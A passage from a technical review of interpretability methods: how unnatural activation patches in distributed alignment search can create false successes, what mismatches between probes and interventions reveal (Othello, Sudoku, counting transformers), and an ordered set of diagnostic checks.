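| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that its readers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

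Patching a direction in the MLP loses most of its effect after removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole activation vector slightly strengthens the correct answer. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They concluded that the patch had created a pathway instead of revealing one that the model uses.

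Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regarded such effects as facts about distributed representations. They showed that the test in the table's second row would reject even the correct direction in the toy network. The direction for *h*₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Natural activations can vary in directions that do not affect the next step, so a faithful direction may include some of them.

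They also noted that the MLP patch changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time and took this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

The toy example shows that the removal test isn't enough by itself. But it doesn't explain why the MLP has an effect when swapped along one direction and almost none when swapped as a whole, or why random weights also work. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility but thought it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such signals. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where a swap can't bypass the signal that earlier layers pass on.

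### Training a swap to stay close to natural vectors

Luo and colleagues' diffusion model repairs an unnatural vector after an edit. Grant and colleagues instead train the swap to avoid producing one, using the counterfactual latent loss from *Model Alignment Search* (2025). The hypothesised algorithm predicts which value each variable should have after a swap. The researcher finds natural vectors from inputs with those values and averages them to get a target, *h*_CL. The loss for the patched vector *h*′ is

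½‖*h*′ − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*h*′, *h*_CL).

The auxiliary loss falls as the patched vector approaches the target in position and direction. Adding a small multiple of it to the usual Boundless DAS loss reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

They then tested a version of the loss that applies only to the subspaces assigned to the algorithm's variables. The test used synthetic activation vectors from ten classes, arranged on a 2 × 5 grid with 16 extra dimensions of noise. Training on this loss alone, instead of the usual DAS loss, reduced the earth mover's distance in the two grid dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA from 0.997 to 0.9988.

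The new loss also did better when the map was trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, maps that produced larger distances in training had lower IIA on new classes (R² = 0.73).

Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it. The average can also be a bad target for a curved representation. If the hypothesised algorithm leaves out the weekday, averaging over all seven days gives the centre of the circle. The original version of the loss would then pull patched vectors towards the centre, where no day lies.

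### Scoring detectors on planted pathways

In September 2026, Liu and Chen used their hidden pathways as cases with known answers to test whether any detector can identify false successes. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and gendered pronoun tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit has a threshold above the highest input it receives on any benchmark prompt. After each successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the success was false.

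There were four kinds of planted pathway. The first adds new units. The second pushes one existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third does this to 64 neurons. The fourth changes 128 neurons but keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

The best detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, restricts neurons in later layers to their ordinary ranges. Its score is how much this reduces the model's preference for its answer, divided by the size of a typical preference. For example, if the patched model prefers "she" by 4 logits, the restriction reduces that preference to 1, and a typical preference is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

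The next table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a false success above a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Detector | New units, or neurons outside their ranges | Neurons within their ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural vector | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much natural vectors vary in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
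| Grant and colleagues' test, which adds the unnatural part of the patched vector to ordinary runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations close to natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen suggest that distance to the nearest natural vector does so badly because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking edit, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit.

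The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which analyses the models that score responses during training, uses a simpler check. It flags a patch if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations is large, and labels it pernicious if its effect is also large. A genuine swap could meet both conditions and be mislabelled.

Liu and Chen acknowledge that Hidden-Pathway Contribution does well in the first column partly because it tests for the kind of abnormality that those pathways create. For pathways that keep every neuron within its range, moving later activations close to natural ones helps with the Pythia models and with agreement in Qwen, but on the gender task the AUC is still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

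In the unmodified models, successes from standard interventions almost never relied on out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of false successes that involved new units or out-of-range neurons, and at most 2.6% of the others. The result from the unmodified models therefore doesn't rule out that ordinary interventions depend on unusual combinations of neurons, and nobody knows how often they do.

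However, an unexpected success isn't always suspicious. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded in 24–33% of cases after Liu and Chen excluded the top principal component and the direction DAS had first found. None of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons, which suggests that the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

They also tried training DAS to avoid hidden pathways by penalizing unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the gender task with new units or out-of-range neurons, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the subspace that the model normally uses, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

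### False negatives and false positives on curved codes

The onion code shows how an unnatural patch can hide a real variable. In the toy model, the entries of the state for any three-symbol list add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56. Copying the third coordinate from the state for *a c a* into the state for *b a b* gives (0.4, 1.16, 0.4), which no three-symbol list produces because its entries add up to 1.96. After the model outputs *b*, the entries for *a* and *c* are tied, so it can't reliably output the predicted *c*, and the swap fails even though the state encodes the second symbol.

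Patching one coordinate of a circular representation can activate a unit that no natural input activates. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1.5) from a position (*x*, *y*) on the unit circle of days of the week. The largest value of *x* + *y* on the circle is √2, or about 1.41, so no day activates the unit. If the base is Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), and the source is Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0.62, 0.97). The sum is about 1.60, which activates the unit.

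If the unit pushes the output towards the predicted answer, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the first coordinate holds a variable. If the unit pushes the other way, the swap may fail even though the coordinate carries information about the day. Swapping both coordinates gives Tuesday's exact position and leaves the unit inactive. So when a swap succeeds with fewer dimensions than the curve occupies, the experimenter should repeat it with the whole subspace.

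Even a natural-looking patch can mislead if its effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the standard measure of a component's effect also includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, these interactions made some components look inactive and others look more important than they were.

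## Comparison: what mismatches between decoding, behavior and intervention show

Unnatural patches are only one reason a linear test can fail on a network that plainly does the task. The network may use a nonlinear code, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong variable or tested the wrong part of the network. One test rarely separates these explanations, but several together can narrow them down because the explanations predict different patterns of success and failure.

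### What a failed linear test leaves open

There are at least seven explanations for the failure:

- The network uses a nonlinear code, such as the onion code, so no linear subspace isolates the variable.
- The network has not computed the value yet. In the two-bit product example, the layer holds both factors and a later layer multiplies them.
- The experimenter chose the wrong variable, and the network uses a related one.
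- The experimenter chose the wrong layer or position, or changed one copy of the variable while the network relied on another.
- The subspace is too small, like a single coordinate of the weekday circle.
- The optimisation failed, so training missed a subspace that exists.
- The layer holds an unused copy, which a probe can read but later layers ignore.

The table shows which explanations remain after each pattern of results.

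| Does the task | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Linear swap | Nonlinear intervention | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Nonlinear code; value not yet computed; wrong variable |
| Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Wrong variable; wrong layer or position; failed optimisation; a nonlinear code that these methods cannot express |
| Yes | Works | Works | Fails | Works | Subspace too small; failed optimisation; an unused copy that the nonlinear map connects to the output |
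| Yes | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Unused copy; another copy elsewhere; failed optimisation |
| Yes | Fails | Not tried | Works | Not tried | Nonlinear code inside the swapped part; wrong variable; a badly trained probe |
| No | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | The nonlinear methods compute the variable themselves |

The term "nonlinear probe" covers many different tests. On the small recurrent networks, a general-purpose nonlinear probe failed almost as badly as a linear one. Only probes that used each decoded token to help decode the next could reliably recover the list.

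### An Othello board that became linear

The best-known case of an apparently nonlinear code is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

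Linear probes trained to label each square black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while the best two-layer nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%. On a network with random weights, both kinds were wrong on more than 25% of squares, so the nonlinear probe could not have been computing the board by itself.

Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probe to flip discs in the network's board representation. They adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as the other colour, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

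Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. With black and white labels, a nonlinear probe reached 98.7% and a linear probe only 75%. Roughly 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%. The linear probe for black and white had therefore learned almost nothing about colour.

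The new directions also worked in an intervention. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation vectors left 0.10 errors, about as few as the nonlinear edit did, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also suggests that the network tracks discs relative to the current player.

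The nonlinear edit had worked because the player to move is fixed at any point in a game, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours", or the reverse. The edit correctly showed that the network uses its representation of the board, but it could not show that this representation is nonlinear.

Relabelling is risky because a researcher can make almost any code linear by redefining the variable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron that holds the square of a distance. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for its square. The second description seems more natural because Newton's law uses the square. The rules of Othello similarly depend on which discs belong to the player about to move.

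### A readable board that came too late

Editing a linear representation can leave a model's predictions unchanged even where a probe decodes it accurately. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and edited one layer at a time. In the eight-layer network, probes for "mine" and "yours" were 99.5% accurate in each of the last three layers. Edits in the middle layers moved the predictions towards those for the altered board, especially early in the game, but edits in the last two layers had no effect.

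Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished using its representation of the board by then. This makes sense because a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so after computing the state of each square, the network needs some layers to combine information across squares.

The board state could also be decoded from a one-layer network that played legal moves about 95% of the time, but the network apparently did not use it. This result is harder to interpret. The network has almost no computation left after its only layer to combine squares, so the edit had little chance of working.

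Nanda and colleagues found that their edits worked well only when applied to enough layers, perhaps because the network could still use information written by earlier layers. An experimenter who edited a single layer might have concluded that the representation there was unused, when it was one of several copies.

### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Sudoku provides a second case of a wrong variable. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a Sudoku solver. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They fitted linear probes after the network had read all the clues but before it placed a digit.

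| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | 0.80 |
| Whether a digit could go in a cell | 729 | 1.0 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 1.0 |

In the last two rows of the table, a prediction counts only if the probes get all nine digits right for a cell, or one digit right for all 27 rows, columns and boxes.

The rules of Sudoku explain the difference. A digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. A linear probe can check this by adding three signals, one each for whether the digit appears in the row, column and box. The same signals don't always identify the digit already in a cell. If a cell holds a 5, and its row, column and box each contain a 7 elsewhere, the signals for 5 and 7 are identical.

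The directions of the candidate probes fit this account. Probes for the same digit in two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared only a row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared a box and also a row or column, and close to zero if they shared none of these. However, Kniazev and Fijalkow used only linear probes, so the network might also store each cell's contents in a nonlinear form.

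To test whether the network uses these directions, they took 300 boards and the digit the network was about to place on each. They copied three coordinates from the network's state after that placement. These coordinates should encode that the digit is already in the row, column and box. The logit of the original placement fell by about 25 at its most affected layer, and the network's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

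But the swap also changed the top choice in 99% of cases at the earliest layer, well before the probes could read the rows, columns and boxes reliably. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions. The output vectors for placements in the same row, column or box are similar to each other, so the swap may have lowered the original placement's score directly.

A more specific test is to take a single attention head that attends to one region of the board and replace its output with the head's average output. This raised the logits of illegal placements in that region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered them in a comparable region elsewhere on the board.

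### Counting: tokens that matter and tokens that a probe can read

In the Othello and Sudoku networks, choosing a better variable made decoding and intervention agree in at least some layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch that nobody has yet resolved this way. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on new images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has one token for each, plus a CLS token that it uses to produce its answer.

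Huang and Chang made pairs of images, one with shapes A and B and the other with only A. They copied whole tokens between the model's runs on the two images, one layer at a time. Copying B's token into the run without B changed the answer from 1 to 2 only in early layers, as expected if the model first processes patches locally.

Surprisingly, the answer also changed when the copied token came from shape A, which is in both images. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. So A's token must carry some information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes could decode the total count only weakly from such tokens at this depth. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect.

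The results for the CLS token were different. A probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers and overwrites whatever the experimenter inserts there. They describe this explanation as preliminary, but they checked the overall pattern on 20 pairs of images.

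### Probes that find the wrong direction

When a probe works but a swap along its direction fails, it is tempting to conclude that the layer holds an unused copy. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the probe may simply have chosen a bad direction. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises only the decoding error, with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. Along each principal component, the probe's weight is

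*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Ordinary least squares sets λ to 0.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1. A strong component has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1, while a faint one has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The strong component accounts for 25% of the target's variance and the faint one for only 1%. But without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points within 1.5 degrees of the faint component. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points almost exactly along the strong component.

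The faint component slightly improves decoding, so an experimenter who looks only at accuracy would prefer the first probe. But a swap along that probe's direction would hardly change the activation vector.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts that ended with a person's name and "was born in 19". They swapped the activation along one direction at layer 8 between prompts about two people, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person whose activation was swapped in. In the table, decoding error is the mean squared error on birth years scaled to variance 1, and swap error is in squared decades.

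| Direction | Decoding error | Swap error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The best decoder's swap error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention, although a direction in the same layer did work for the swap. DAS found no direction that changed the answer, even when it could use any combination of the 100 components with the largest weights in the least-squares probe.

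Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test would have missed the problem in the second experiment, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. There the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect.

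Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's λ using intervention results, so the probe is not a purely observational method. They tested only one large model, and the ridge direction only halved the swap error. Still, the study gives a reason to regularise a probe before using its direction in a swap.

A probe's direction can also mix features that strongly influence the model's answer with features that influence it less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. They removed about 23 features that ranked highly both in the probe and in their influence on the model's answer, which flipped 10.5% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them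 on the other, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

### An order of checks

These cases suggest running the cheap checks on the experimenter's own choices before fitting a nonlinear map:

1. Confirm that the network does the task on the inputs for the test. This rules out a failure that has nothing to do with the code. In one of the five further Pythia runs that Sutter and colleagues examined, the model never learned indirect object identification.

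2. Try other variables that could produce the same behaviour. Success with one of them, in an intervention as well as a probe, makes the wrong variable the likely explanation. Failure rules out only the variables tried.

3. Replace the whole activation vector at each layer and position, then repeat the linear test wherever this changes the answer. This rules out a wrong location. If the linear swap begins to work a layer later, the network probably had not computed the value before. If a readable vector has no effect, replace several layers or positions together before calling it an unused copy.

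4. Increase the size of the subspace until the score stops rising, and compare it with random subspaces of the same size. This rules out a subspace that is too small.

5. Run a positive control by applying the same method to a case where it should succeed. This makes a failed optimisation less likely.

6. Write down a specific nonlinear hypothesis with few parameters, such as the onion edit, and see whether it predicts the output. Give the same method a false target too. A simple formula that succeeds only on the true target is unlikely to be inventing the variable.

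7. Test the fitted intervention on new inputs and on a random network. This helps rule out a map that has memorised examples or does the work itself, as the reversible-network maps did on random language models until they faced new names.

The size check may show that a larger subspace works, as on the weekday circle, or that the readable subspace is irrelevant. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions that a probe used to read distance had no effect on the network, while removing random subspaces of the same size sharply lowered accuracy.

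Removing a subspace can be inconclusive at every size. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that both interpret and generate images. Probes could decode spatial information from the part of each model that interprets images. But removing subspaces from that part, whatever their size, did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, because the information was entangled with general abilities.

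A positive control can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed the direction that most affects the score of a concept's token, which should harm predictions of that concept in particular. At two layers of Pythia-160M, the paper's test detected the effect for 79% and 100% of features. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, it detected the effect for only 7%, but the removal there harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions for 93% of features. The control did not work as intended at that layer, so we can learn little about the test from the low detection rate. Similarly, in the recurrent networks, the bigram swap that Csordás and colleagues used passed its control at 64 units but not at 48.

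Passing the last three checks doesn't prove that a code is nonlinear. The nonlinear map in the two-bit product example has no parameters to fit and works on every input, so only the comparison with later layers would reveal the false positive.

### Applying the checks to Othello and counting

For the Othello network, the second check is enough. The network plays legal moves, and the linear test works once the variable is "mine" or "yours", so a nonlinear hypothesis is unnecessary. If Li and colleagues had skipped to the last check, comparing the trained network with a random one would not have revealed their error, because their nonlinear probe did far better on the trained network. That comparison can show that training created the information, but not which variable describes it best.

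The counting transformer passes the first check with 100% accuracy, and Huang and Chang's copying experiments cover the third. They copied whole tokens, so the size of the subspace is not an issue. The probe has a partial positive control because the same kind of probe decoded the count from object tokens in the final layers. The two main remaining explanations for the middle layers are a nonlinear code for the total and a different variable that helps the model compute it.

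Copying a rectangle's token from a three-shape image into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the model's answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The token may hold only part of the count, or the model may combine it with other tokens that still indicate a single shape. Copying all the tokens except CLS would help distinguish these possibilities, as would probing the object tokens for simpler variables, such as whether the image contains any other shape.
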